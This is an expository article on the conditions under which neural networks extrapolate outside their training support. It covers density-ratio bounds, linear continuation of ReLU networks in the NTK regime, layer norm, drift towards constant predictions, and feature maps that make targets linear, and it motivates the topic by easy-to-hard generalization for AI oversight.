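# Structural assumptions under which neural networks extrapolate beyond their training range

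## What it means to predict outside the training range

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function's outputs match the labels on a set of examples. Extrapolation is prediction on inputs outside the range of those examples. For instance, a network trained on the prices of houses between 50 and 200 square metres extrapolates when it predicts the price of a 400-square-metre house. Networks tend to be accurate inside the training range and unreliable outside it. In 1992, researchers showed that plain networks fail to extrapolate even simple polynomials.

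Extrapolation is of practical interest because people can label easy problems reliably but hard ones much less so. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that people with or working towards a PhD can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics questions wrong, even though the questions have objective answers. A developer who trains a network only on easy problems therefore needs to know when it will answer harder ones correctly.

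This is the question of easy-to-hard generalization, and it matters for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider training AI research agents on tasks that people can grade and trusting the skill to carry over to tasks that people cannot. They point out that nobody can measure the carry-over directly without a way to grade the harder task. Experiments on problems with known answers have given mixed results. Hase and colleagues found that language models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found that the benefit was inconsistent and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges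 and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several techniques for steering models on tasks beyond human supervision, and none worked well on all three of the difficulties they built into their datasets.

Any theory of extrapolation needs a more precise definition of "outside" the training range, partly because "harder" can mean several things. *DART* (2026), a paper on teaching networks to run algorithms, defines one puzzle as harder than another if its shortest solution is longer. By that definition, a hard maze can be clearly outside the range of the easy ones. Hase and colleagues also list looser senses, such as problems that only specialists can solve or that take people longer. A question that is harder in one of these senses may look much like an easy one on the page.

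### Support and the ways of leaving it

A courier company might want to predict the cost of a delivery from the parcel's weight, using data on past parcels that weighed between 0 and 10 kg. The support of the training data is the set of inputs that the training distribution can produce, here the interval from 0 to 10. More precisely, an input belongs to the support if every open region around it, however small, has positive probability (Chen and Xia, 2026, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*).

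The support includes more than the training examples. The company may never have carried a parcel of exactly 6.283 kg, but such a parcel lies in the support, and predicting its cost is an ordinary machine learning task. The support can also have gaps. If every past parcel weighed either less than 4 kg or more than 6 kg, then a 5 kg parcel is outside the support even though it lies between those weights, and predicting its cost counts as extrapolation in the sense used here.

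Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, turn this into a quantity. Let g be the true function, f the trained model, and ℓ a loss that scores the gap between their outputs (the squared difference, for instance). Let P be a distribution over inputs outside the support. The extrapolation error is the average loss over P:

E[ ℓ( f(x), g(x) ) ], with x drawn from P.

A model extrapolates well if this number is small. The number depends on P, so a courier model might perform acceptably on parcels of 10 to 11 kg but very badly on parcels of 10 to 100 kg.

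*Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta et al., 2023) distinguishes milder and more severe ways that test inputs can differ from training inputs, as follows.

- **A shift within the support.** The company's old parcels were spread evenly from 0 to 10 kg, and its new customer sends only parcels of 8 to 10 kg. On a number line, the new points crowd into one end of the old interval and never leave it.
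- **Inputs outside the support.** The new customer sends parcels of 15 kg. The new points sit on a stretch of the line where the training distribution never put any.
- **Unseen combinations.** Now each parcel has a weight and a destination. The company has sent light parcels at home and abroad, and heavy parcels at home, but never a heavy parcel abroad. Plotted on a plane, the training data form an L, and the new parcel falls in the missing corner.

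An unseen combination is an input whose parts each occurred in training, but never together, so it lies outside the training support. Such gaps are common. Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023), in *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, mention photographs that pair a known object with a known background for the first time, and robots that meet new combinations of mass, shape and size. Xu and colleagues give the example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts.

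### Why the usual guarantee stops at the edge

There is a simple guarantee for a shift within the support, and the line of algebra that proves it also shows where it fails.

The density ratio at an input x is the probability density of x at test time divided by its density in training. The courier's old parcels had density 1/10 per kilogram, and the new customer's have density 1/2 between 8 and 10 kg, so the ratio there is 5. Write κ for the largest value that the ratio takes anywhere. Netanyahu and colleagues prove what they describe as a folklore result:

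test risk ≤ κ × training risk,

where risk means the expected loss under the distribution in question. The test risk is a sum, over all inputs, of test density times loss. The test density never exceeds κ times the training density, and the loss is never negative, so swapping one density for the other can only make the sum larger, and what comes out is κ times the training risk. A courier model with an average squared error of 0.2 in training can have an average squared error of at most 1.0 on the heavy parcels.

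Outside the support, the training density is zero and the ratio is infinite. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) gives a simple example in which training inputs are uniform over the whole numbers 1 to n and test inputs are uniform over 1 to n + 1. With n = 10, the ratio of test to training probability is 10/11 at each of the first ten numbers and infinite at 11. No finite κ bounds the ratio, and even zero training risk gives no information about the loss at 11.

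The same paper has a second example that is closer to how hard problems turn up in practice. Both distributions cover every whole number from 0 upwards, with probabilities that shrink geometrically, but more slowly at test time. If the training probability halves at each step and the test probability falls by a quarter, the ratio of test to training probability at k is 0.5 × 1.5^k, which is about 29 at k = 10 and over 1,600 at k = 20. Every test value is still within the training support, but a training set of ten thousand examples would almost certainly contain no 20, so whether 20 is in the support makes little practical difference to the person training the network.

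Test risk is an average, so it can hide errors on inputs outside the training support. If the loss is bounded and only 1% of test inputs fall outside the support, those inputs can add at most 1% of the maximum loss to the test risk. A model can therefore score well while getting every one of them wrong. When the goal is to solve problems harder than any in training, all of the test inputs may fall outside the support, and their errors can then raise the test risk as high as the maximum loss.

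A standard correction weights training examples by the density ratio, so those that resemble the test inputs count more. In *Engression* (2023), Shen and Meinshausen note that earlier theory assumed a bounded ratio, which requires the test support to lie inside the training support. They add that the weights tend to infinity where the training density tends to zero, which makes the correction infeasible for conformal prediction (a method for attaching reliable error bars to predictions). Outside the training support, the correction cannot restore the guarantee because there are no training examples to weight.

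Chen and Xia find a related fault in a more elaborate bound, which adds to the training error a measure of how far the inputs have moved and a term for how much the correct labels differ between training and test. Computing the last term over the test inputs requires the training-time labelling rule at inputs that training did not cover. The rule is undefined there and can take any value, so the bound becomes loose and impossible to estimate. They instead match test inputs with nearby training inputs and compare the labels of each pair, assuming that the model's output changes at a limited rate. The resulting bound is well defined even when the training and test supports differ, but it needs labels for the test inputs, which are unavailable when the problems are too hard to label.

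### Two functions that fit equally well

The failure of one particular bound might only mean that nobody has found a better one. A two-line example rules that out:

f(x) = x

g(x) = x + c · max(0, x − 1)

Suppose all training inputs lie in [0, 1]. On that interval the second term of g is zero, so f and g are equal for every value of c. At x = 3 they differ by 2c. With c = −1, g is constant at 1 for x ≥ 1; with c = 10, g(3) = 23 while f(3) = 3. If f is the true function and g is the model, the extrapolation error of g under squared loss, averaged uniformly over [1, 3], is 4c²/3, which can be arbitrarily large.

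Both functions have zero training error. They also have zero error on held-out examples, because those come from [0, 1] too, and a million more examples from the same interval would not distinguish them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that any number of classifiers always fit a given dataset perfectly and disagree on unseen cases. This is true inside the support as well, but there further data can expose the bad candidates. More data from inside the support can never show which candidates are wrong outside it. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for noisy data.

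Unseen combinations have the same problem, although the inputs look more familiar. In *Stable but Hidden*, Sevi and Laulainen (2026) study materials containing two elements, A and B, that each appear in the training data but never in the same compound. Let a and b be the amounts of A and B. The product a·b is zero on every training example, so adding λ·a·b to any candidate function leaves its fit unchanged, for any number λ.

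They also calculate the error this causes. Suppose the truth is a known function plus either λ·a·b or −λ·a·b. Both possibilities produce the same training data, so any method must make the same prediction in both cases. The best prediction is midway between the two, which gives a squared error of λ²a²b² in either case, regardless of the size of the dataset.

Training several models and distrusting their predictions where they disagree can fail to catch errors outside the training range. Sevi and Laulainen show that if all the models leave out the product term, they agree on the same wrong answer. In their experiments on materials data, disagreement among models was a poor guide to which pairs of elements would be hard to predict. Measuring some compounds that contain both elements does help, because those measurements are the first to provide information about λ. For problems that humans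 can't label, the equivalent would be a supply of correct answers to hard problems, which the developer doesn't have.

So something other than the data has to determine c or λ. Choosing c = 0 because it gives the simpler function may be sensible, but it is an assumption about the task, and it fails for any quantity that bends at 1.

### The networks in question

A trained network always gives some answer at x = 3, and the network and its training procedure determine what that answer is.

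The plainest kind of network is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. It takes a list of numbers, forms a number of weighted sums of them, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum. The next layer does the same to the results, with weights of its own. The commonest nonlinearity in this literature is the ReLU, which is the function max(0, x): it leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With one layer of m ReLU units and a single input, an MLP computes

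f(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁x + b₁) + … + aₘ·max(0, wₘx + bₘ),

and training adjusts the a's, w's and b's. Given enough units, an MLP can come as close as desired to any continuous function on a bounded range.

Gradient descent is the usual way to adjust a network's weights. It starts with random values, computes how a small change in each weight would change the training loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

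For positive inputs, the function g from the example is a small ReLU network, max(0, x) + c·max(0, x − 1). If the training inputs all lie in [0, 1], the second unit always outputs zero. Changing c then has no effect on the training loss, so gradient descent leaves c at its random initial value. Training has more influence on a wide network, because most of its units are active somewhere in the training range. Xu and colleagues start from the observation that a large network has the capacity to do anything outside the support, but gradient descent constrains which function it learns, and the result follows a pattern that one can analyse.

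Many of the tasks on which networks have extrapolated well involve graphs, meaning sets of nodes joined by edges, such as towns joined by roads. A graph neural network, or GNN, keeps a list of numbers for each node and updates it in rounds. Write hₖ(u) for the numbers at node u after round k, and w(v,u) for the features of the edge from v to u, such as the length of a road. In the common version that Xu and colleagues describe, one update is

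hₖ(u) = Σ MLPₖ( hₖ₋₁(u), hₖ₋₁(v), w(v,u) ), summed over all neighbours v of u.

For each neighbour v of a node u, an MLP takes the current numbers at u, the current numbers at v and the edge between them, and outputs a message to u. The sum of these messages becomes u's new list of numbers. If the MLP always outputs 1, one round gives each node a count of its neighbours. After K rounds, a node's numbers can depend on anything up to K steps away. The rule for combining messages is called the aggregation, and it can be a maximum or a minimum instead of a sum. For tasks that need one answer for the whole graph, a final step called the readout pools the numbers from all the nodes and passes them through another MLP.

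Every node uses the same MLP, so a GNN trained on graphs of ten nodes will run on graphs of ten thousand, but it may not give the right answer. A node with three neighbours in training may have three hundred in the larger graph, and the sum of their messages can then be far larger than any input the next MLP received in training. That MLP would then have to extrapolate outside the support of its own training inputs.

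### Five assumptions

The literature relies mainly on five kinds of assumption. A ReLU MLP trained by gradient descent continues in nearly straight lines beyond its data, so it predicts correctly if the target does the same. If the target curves, someone who knows its form can sometimes transform the inputs before training so that the target is linear in the transformed inputs. A network's architecture can match the steps of an algorithm, with the difficult nonlinear operations built in, so that each learned part has only a simple function to fit. For unseen combinations, the answers may have low rank, meaning that a few numbers computed from each part determine the answer for every pair, provided that the training pairs cover enough of the possibilities. Finally, a longer problem may need only more repetitions of a step that the network has already learned on short ones.

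## Why ReLU networks continue in straight lines

A network of ReLU units fitted to y = x² on inputs between 0 and 1 can match the curve closely there. At x = 1, the curve has height 1 and slope 2, so a network that keeps that slope predicts 2x − 1 for larger x. It predicts 5 at x = 3, where the true value is 9, and 19 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. The error is (x − 1)², which is 0.01 at x = 1.1 but grows without limit.

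Xu and colleagues found that almost all the ReLU MLPs they measured continued in nearly straight lines beyond their training range, and they proved a version of the result for an idealised network.

### The theorem and its proof

The proof concerns a network in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. Such a network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights with a particular scaling, and trains by gradient descent in infinitesimally small steps. With so many weights, each one needs to move only a tiny amount to fit the data, and this makes the outcome of training simple enough to write down. It equals kernel regression, a standard method that predicts from similarity to the training examples:

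f(x) = α₁·K(x, x₁) + … + αₙ·K(x, xₙ).

Here x₁ to xₙ are the training inputs, and α₁ to αₙ are the coefficients that make f match the labels. The kernel K(x, x′) measures how strongly a small weight change that raises the output at x′ also raises it at x. K is fixed for a given architecture, so one can work out how f behaves far from the data without training a network.

Let v be a direction (a vector of length 1), so that tv is the point at distance t from the origin in that direction. Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues covers a two-layer ReLU network, meaning one hidden layer followed by a weighted sum, trained with squared loss in the NTK regime. For each direction v there is a number β_v such that, for every h > 0,

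f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β_v · h as t → ∞,

and the slope between the two points differs from β_v by an amount of order 1/t. Doubling the distance roughly halves that difference. The value of β_v depends on the training data and on the direction, so the same network can rise along one ray from the origin and fall along another.

The 1/t rate is easiest to see with a single input. A unit max(0, wx + b) is flat on one side of the point −b/w and sloped on the other, and the network can bend only at such points. In the NTK regime, training hardly changes the weights, so the bends stay near their random starting positions. If w and b are initially drawn from a standard normal distribution, the share of units that bend somewhere beyond x = t is arctan(1/t)/π, or about 10% at t = 3, 3% at t = 10 and 0.3% at t = 100. When t is large, the number of bends beyond it therefore falls in proportion to 1/t.

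The general proof is similar. A unit is active at tv if t(w·v) + b ≥ 0, or equivalently if w·v + b/t ≥ 0. As t grows, b/t approaches zero, so whether the unit is active eventually depends only on the direction v, and the set of active units stops changing. Each active unit adds a fixed amount to the slope, and these amounts sum to β_v.

The remaining units switch on or off between tv and (t + h)v. Their contributions to the output can grow with t, so they could change the slope. Xu and colleagues show that the share of these units is of order h/(t(t + h)), which is small enough that their total effect on the slope shrinks like 1/(t + h).

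It may seem that none of this needs a proof. A ReLU network with finitely many units is made of finitely many linear pieces, so it must become linear eventually. But "eventually" could be very far away. A network with enough units could follow x² accurately up to x = 1,000 and only then go straight, and for most purposes that would count as successful extrapolation. The theorem shows that gradient descent doesn't find such a network when the data stop at 1, at least in the idealised setting. (The counting argument also says nothing about an infinitely wide network, which can have infinitely many pieces.)

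The slope of 2 in the opening example comes from observation, not from the theorem. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on a sine wave, a line and a parabola. The networks typically continued whatever local trend they had near the edge of the data. For x², the exact slope matters little, since no straight line stays close to a parabola for long.

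### How soon real networks go straight

A rate of 1/t is slow, and real networks have finite width and can have more than two layers. Xu and colleagues therefore measured how straight the predictions of ordinary trained networks are. They used more than 2,000 combinations of dataset, depth, width, learning rate and other settings. For each combination, they picked 5,000 random directions and took about 100 predictions along each, from the edge of the training range to roughly ten times its size. They fitted a line to the predictions in each direction and measured the fit with R², which equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a line.

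According to the main text, R² was always above 0.99, but the appendix gives the more careful figure of more than 96% of cases. A threshold of 0.99 is also a little less strict than it sounds. Between 1 and 11, a straight line fits the square root function with an R² of about 0.98 and x² with about 0.96. So the measurements rule out a network that follows a parabola, but a gentle curve could still pass.

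Even so, most networks straightened out right at the edge of the data, much sooner than the theorem requires. One likely reason is that training does move the bends in networks of ordinary width. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted x² with networks of twelve ReLU units and increased the number of training points from 5 to 150. The error inside the range fell by a factor of about eight, while the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. Most of the gain came from putting the bends in better places, and a bend beyond the last data point would not improve the fit to the training data.

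Xu and colleagues next tested which target functions the networks could extrapolate. They trained the networks on 20,000 points from a cube or sphere around the origin, reaching out to 0.5 or 1, and tested them out to 2, 5 or 10. The networks generally failed on quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots, whatever the settings.

ReLU networks could extrapolate the L1 norm, |x₁| + … + |x_d|, correctly. This function has corners only where some coordinate is zero, and it is straight along any ray from the origin, which is all that Theorem 1 requires. Success depended on the settings, even for the one-dimensional function |x|, where one network continued both arms of the V correctly and another, with different settings, did not. Linear targets were much easier, and networks extrapolated them well under many settings.

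### When the line has the right slope

Theorem 1 guarantees that a ReLU network continues in a straight line, but not that the line matches the target. Suppose the target is g(x) = x and every training input is positive. A ReLU network can represent both x and max(0, x), which agree on these inputs but differ on negative ones.

An idealised network without the constants b learns max(0, x). A unit max(0, wx) is active on positive inputs if w > 0 and on negative inputs if w < 0. Training on positive inputs therefore changes only the units with w > 0, and none of those is active at x = −2. The network predicts 0 there, but the true value is −2. With the constants included, the prediction at −2 need not be exactly 0, but nothing in the training data makes it −2.

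Lemma 1 of Xu and colleagues gives a training set that removes the ambiguity. Suppose the inputs have d coordinates and the target is linear, g(x) = β·x. If the training set contains d mutually perpendicular vectors and their d opposites, a two-layer ReLU network trained in the NTK regime equals g everywhere. In two dimensions, the four points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) are enough. If the target is 3x₁ − 2x₂, their labels are 3, −2, −3 and 2, and the trained network predicts exactly 1,000 at (1000, 1000).

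Ordinary linear regression would need only the first two of those points. The network also needs their opposites because each unit is active on only half of the space. Exactly one member of each opposite pair activates a given unit, so every unit is active on a training point along each of the d perpendicular directions. Xu and colleagues checked the lemma by exact kernel regression on 100 randomly rotated training sets of this kind, and the test errors were zero to within the computer's precision.

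Training data usually can't be chosen this precisely, so Theorem 2 replaces the 2d points with a condition on the training distribution. The distribution's support must contain a connected set with a point in every direction from the origin, meaning that for any non-zero vector w, some positive multiple of w lies in the set. A cube or the surface of a sphere around the origin qualifies. Under this condition, the trained network converges to the linear target everywhere as the number of training examples grows, because a large enough random sample will contain points very close to a set that satisfies the lemma, and small changes in the training points change the network's predictions only slightly.

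This condition depends on which directions the data cover, not on how far they extend. Data that extend only to 1 in all directions are enough for predictions at 1,000. Data that cover only half of the directions are not enough, even if they extend to 1,000.

The experimental results are consistent with this. Xu and colleagues trained networks on linear functions of up to 32 inputs, using data from cubes and spheres of size 5 or 10, and tested them out to 20 or 50. Errors were small when the training data covered all directions, but much larger when one coordinate was fixed at 0.1 or some coordinates were kept positive or negative.

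This condition is hard to meet in practice. Weights, prices, lengths and counts are never negative, so data with 32 such features occupy only one of the 2³² (about four billion) regions that differ in the signs of the coordinates. Subtracting the average from each feature would center the data on the origin. This probably helps, but it also gives a linear target a constant term, which the theorem as stated does not include. Shifting the origin does not help with a feature that never varied in training.

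A ReLU network can extrapolate from easy problems to harder ones only if the target is linear in the inputs and the easy problems already vary in every direction in which the harder ones differ. Few tasks meet the first condition with their raw inputs.

### Other activations, deeper networks and layer norm

The straight lines come from the ReLU, and networks with other nonlinearities continue differently outside the training range. Xu and colleagues also trained MLPs with tanh (an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1), cosine and quadratic activations. Each type extrapolated well when the target resembled its activation, but with limits. Tanh networks extrapolated only tanh targets, and only if the training range was wide. Quadratic networks extrapolated quadratic targets with two layers but not with four, because each added layer squares again, making a four-layer network a polynomial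 of degree up to 8. Cosine networks were hard to train with more than a couple of inputs. So a different activation only changes which targets a network can extrapolate, and the developer still has to know the target's shape in advance.

Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove that the output of a tanh or sigmoid network with a single input approaches a constant exponentially fast as the input moves away from the training interval. This fits the tanh experiments, where the training data ran from −100 to 100 and the target was flat long before the edge of that range.

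In their informal summary, the network flattens as it nears the border of the training range, which is a stronger claim than they prove. The flattening can be very slow, depending on the weights. For example, 100·tanh(x/100) is 9.97 at x = 10, almost indistinguishable from the line y = x, and levels off only when x is in the hundreds.

They also tried a remedy, a weighted sum of sigmoid subnetworks of different depths. It cut the average squared error outside the training range from 1.172 to 0.082 on a sine wave and from 0.218 to 0.149 on a quadratic, but raised it from 0.0018 to 0.0076 on tanh. Each subnetwork's output still flattens far enough from the data, and so does their sum, so any improvement must be limited to inputs near the data.

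Rocha and colleagues measured a network using GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and found that it diverged on both sides. A single GELU unit approaches a sloped line on one side and zero on the other, but a network normally has units that grow in each direction, so divergence on both sides makes sense. Networks that multiply their layers' outputs together, element by element, behave more like polynomials. The survey *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025) cites a theorem that these networks can extrapolate to nonlinear functions.

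Depth matters much less for the ReLU. Ziomek and colleagues extended the NTK analysis to fully connected networks with any number of layers. Doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output, and stacking layers preserves this property, so predictions far from the training data still grow at most in proportion to distance. They also proved that for some training sets the prediction, averaged over random starting weights, grows without bound.

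A single layer norm anywhere in the network prevents this. Layer norm subtracts the mean of a layer's unit values and divides by their standard deviation. Far from the origin, those values all grow roughly in proportion to t, so the division cancels the t. Ziomek and colleagues prove that the average prediction then stays below a fixed bound for any input. In their experiments, the networks with layer norm levelled off soon after the edge of the data.

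Whether that is an improvement depends on the target. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks to predict a structural property of proteins from data on small proteins, then tested them on larger ones. Networks with and without layer norm did about equally well on small proteins (R² of 0.60 and 0.58), but on larger ones R² was 0.50 with layer norm and 0.31 without. The networks without layer norm made more extreme predictions. But a bounded function can't equal a linear one, so the result in Theorem 2 can't hold for a network with layer norm. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that continuing the linear trend would be desirable for some datasets.

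Linear extrapolation also has an exception within the original setting. Theorem 1 covers moving away from the origin, but a network can also be trained on data far from the origin and evaluated near it. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) shows that a two-layer ReLU network in the NTK regime, with all its training data very far from the origin, predicts a quadratic function near the origin, though the function's curvature can be zero in some directions.

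The positions of the bends make this plausible. If the weights and constants come from a standard normal distribution, half of the units in a one-input network bend within distance 1 of the origin. When a network is trained on inputs around 1,000 and tested near 0, the path from the training inputs to the test inputs runs through the region where most of its bends are. Kim's result doesn't contradict Theorem 1, but it means that "ReLU networks extrapolate linearly" is only safe to assume when moving outwards from the origin.

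### Why unfamiliar images get an average answer

So far the inputs have been short lists of numbers. For images and text, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that predictions often drift instead towards a single constant as inputs become less like the training data.

The constant is usually close to the best prediction a model could make without using the input. With squared loss, that is the average training label. For a classifier, it is the frequency of each class in the training data. If 10% of the training images are cats, an image unlike anything in training will tend to get a cat probability near 10%.

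Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, using three loss functions and both convolutional networks and transformers. To score how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a separate small classifier to tell it apart from the training set. The easier the two sets were to tell apart, the closer the main network's predictions were to the constant.

The paper also investigates the mechanism. Each layer of a trained network responds mainly to the few directions in which the training inputs vary. An unfamiliar input has less of its content in those directions, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then depends mostly on the constants b, which are the same for every input. Setting the signal at a late layer to zero in the paper's networks gave an output close to the best constant.

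*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion by following the kernel throughout training instead of fixing it at the start. Training provides only weak or ambiguous corrections for test inputs that depend on gradient directions absent from the training data. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the classes seen in training separated into clusters, while the unseen digits 5 to 9 stayed mixed.

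The drift towards a constant has exceptions. Adversarial images, which an attacker alters to fool the network, produced a stronger signal than normal ones and pushed predictions away from the constant. In a model that estimated age from photographs, predictions drifted towards the constant when the images were blurred but away from it when they had speckled noise. The model predicted higher ages for noisier faces, perhaps because it treated rough texture as wrinkles.

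A single network can extrapolate in a straight line for some inputs and towards a constant output for others. The theoretical part of Kang and colleagues' paper uses ReLU networks without the constants b. In such a network, doubling the input exactly doubles the output, which is straight-line growth. Turning the input towards an unfamiliar direction without making it larger shrinks the output. Straight-line growth therefore applies when inputs leave the training range by getting bigger, as with heavier parcels or longer distances. A constant output is the better guess when inputs stay about the same size but change in kind, as when sketches replace photographs. Ziomek and colleagues add that in very high dimensions most pairs of training inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the conditions for runaway growth rarely arise.

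Hard problems can involve larger inputs or less familiar ones. A sum with larger numbers is a larger input if the network receives the numbers as quantities. A harder physics question is a text of ordinary length about less familiar things, and a model that drifts towards a constant output will tend to give the answers that were most common among the easy training questions.

Falling back on an average seldom gives the right answer, but a developer can at least arrange for it to give a cautious one. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action on an image task with ten classes. The reward was 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong label and 0 for abstaining. Naming any class earns −3.5 on average, so a network that falls back on averages will abstain. As the images became noisier, the network abstained more often, while an ordinary classifier kept naming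 classes.

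## Choosing inputs that make the target linear

Straight-line continuation fails for y = x², but log y = 2 log x is linear in log x. Someone who knows that the target is a power of x can take logarithms of the inputs and labels, fit a line, and exponentiate its predictions.

Suppose the target is y = x² and the training inputs lie between 1 and 2. In natural logarithms, the point (1, 1) becomes (0, 0) and the point (2, 4) becomes (0.693, 1.386), so the line through them has slope 2. At x = 10, log x is 2.303 and the line gives 4.605. Undoing the logarithm gives 100, which is correct. Noise can still cause large errors. If it changes the fitted slope from 2 to 1.9, the prediction at x = 10 drops from 100 to 79.

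A feature map φ is a fixed transformation of the input, applied before the model receives it. The label can have its own invertible transformation ψ, such as the logarithm here. Aguilar and colleagues state when such a choice guarantees correct extrapolation. Let f be the true function. If the model can represent a function g with

g(φ(x)) = ψ(f(x)) for every x, inside the training range and outside it,

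and training recovers g exactly, then the error is zero on any test distribution. (Undoing ψ on both sides gives f itself.) They work through three cases in which g is linear and two noiseless training points are almost always enough to find it:

- **Power laws**, a·x^β: use log x as the input and log y as the label.
- **Exponentials**, a·e^(βx): use x as the input and log y as the label.
- **Sine waves**, A·sin(x + p): use sin x and cos x as inputs, since the wave equals A cos p · sin x + A sin p · cos x.

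The sine map can also remove the need to extrapolate. Sine and cosine repeat every 2π, so the input 7 has the same features as 0.717, and a test input far outside the training range can have the same features as a training input. The model then only has to interpolate. Logarithms only bring test inputs closer to the training range. They map a training range of 1 to 2 onto 0 to 0.69 and a test range of 2 to 10 onto 0.69 to 2.30, so the model still has to extrapolate, though now in a straight line.

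### Why the training data may not settle the choice

Each map suits one kind of target, and the training data can be consistent with several. The polynomial

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880

The degree-9 Taylor polynomial of sin x differs from sin x by at most about 0.007 between −π and π, but at 3π, where sin x is 0, the polynomial is about 800.

Aguilar and colleagues put a limit on how well anyone can tell two such candidates apart. Call the training range the window W, and let ε be the root-mean-square difference between the candidates over the training distribution on W. One of the two generates n labels, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Any procedure that uses only these data to name the true candidate has some chance of being right when the first is true and some chance when the second is. The smaller of these chances is at most

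Φ(t/2), where t = √n · ε / σ.

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, so the limit is one half, or chance, when t = 0. For the sine and the polynomial, ε is 0.0016. With 128 training points and noise of 0.1, t is 0.18 and the limit is 54%. Raising the limit to 95% would take at least 42,000 points.

The proof first holds the inputs fixed. Each candidate predicts a list of n labels, and the noise has the same distribution for both lists. The best procedure picks the list closer to the observed labels, and it succeeds with average probability Φ(S/2σ), where S is the distance between the two lists. Averaged over random inputs, S² is at most nε², which leads to the bound. The bound also applies to held-out error and cross-validation, because they use data from the same window.

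The bound is weak when noise is low or data are plentiful, because Φ(t/2) is then close to 1. But if two candidates agree exactly on the window, as x and x + max(0, x − 1) do on [0, 1], then ε is zero and the bound is one half regardless of the noise level or the amount of data.

Data from just past the boundary can separate the candidates. When t is computed from the number of points in a strip beyond the boundary and the root-mean-square gap at those points, the best test between two known candidates is right with probability exactly Φ(t/2). If the gap grows by at least r per unit of distance, the root-mean-square gap over a strip of width δ is at least rδ/√3 for evenly spread points. A strip of width √3·ε/r therefore has a root-mean-square gap at least as large as that of the whole window. For x and x + max(0, x − 1), 25 points spread between 1 and 1.1, with noise of 0.1, raise the chance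 of choosing correctly from 50% to about 93%.

Aguilar and colleagues tested two ways of choosing among four sets of inputs for a sine wave: sine and cosine, powers of x up to 7, powers of x up to 9, and x alone. The training data ran from −π to 0. Five-fold cross-validation selected sine and cosine in 244 of 300 trials and one of the two polynomials in the other 56. Scoring the candidates on data from 0 to π selected sine and cosine every time.

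That second range is as wide as the training range, so it extends well beyond "just past the boundary". With a strip of 0.02, slightly wider than the theoretical minimum, the choice was right only 57–69% of the time, worse than cross-validation. The strip had to be about 5% as wide as the training range to beat cross-validation, and about 20% as wide to choose correctly 99% of the time. The theoretical width guarantees a gap between the candidates, but a few noisy points may not reveal it. The method also needs correct labels for inputs outside the original training range.

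### The right map with the wrong model

The table gives some of Aguilar and colleagues' results for simple functions. Each error is the average absolute error as a percentage of the average size of the true values, so a model that always predicts 0 scores 100%. TabPFN is a pretrained network for tabular data that predicts from examples supplied at run time, without changing its weights.

| True function | Input → label | Model | Error outside the training range |
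|---|---|---|---|
| sin x | x → y | MLP | 155.9% |
| sin x | sin x, cos x → y | MLP | 0.3% |
| sin x | x → y | TabPFN | 226.2% |
| sin x | sin x, cos x → y | TabPFN | 0.1% |
| x² | x → y | MLP | 85.1% |
| x² | log x → log y | MLP | 83.3% |
| x² | log x → log y | TabPFN | 85.4% |
| x² | log x → log y | Linear regression | 3.2% |
| x² | x → log y | Linear regression | over 9,999% |
| 4^(x−1) | x → log y | Linear regression | 12.8% |
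| 4^(x−1) | log x → log y | Linear regression | 99.8% |

For the sine, training inputs ran from −π to π and test inputs from π to 3π. Both MLPs had an error of 0.3% inside the training range, so their performance there gave no reason to prefer either one. If the true function had been the polynomial, the MLP with sine and cosine inputs would have been the wrong choice, with an error of 99.8%.

The functions x² and 4^(x−1) are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and stay close between those points, but at x = 10 they are 100 and 262,144. Linear regression did well on each function with the input map that makes it linear, and very badly with the other function's map. The MLP and TabPFN failed on x² even with the correct map because their predictions level off outside the training range. TabPFN's predictions stay within the range of the labels it received, and the MLP used tanh units, which saturate. A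 ReLU network, which continues in nearly straight lines, would probably have done better with the logarithms.

Linear regression does not always work well with the chosen inputs. For example, sin x · cos 2x equals ½(sin 3x − sin x), and no weighted sum of the sines and cosines of x and 2x produces sin 3x. Given those sines and cosines as inputs, linear regression had an error of about 82%, while an MLP, which can combine them nonlinearly, had an error of 2.5%.

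### Planets, chemicals, DNA and tissue

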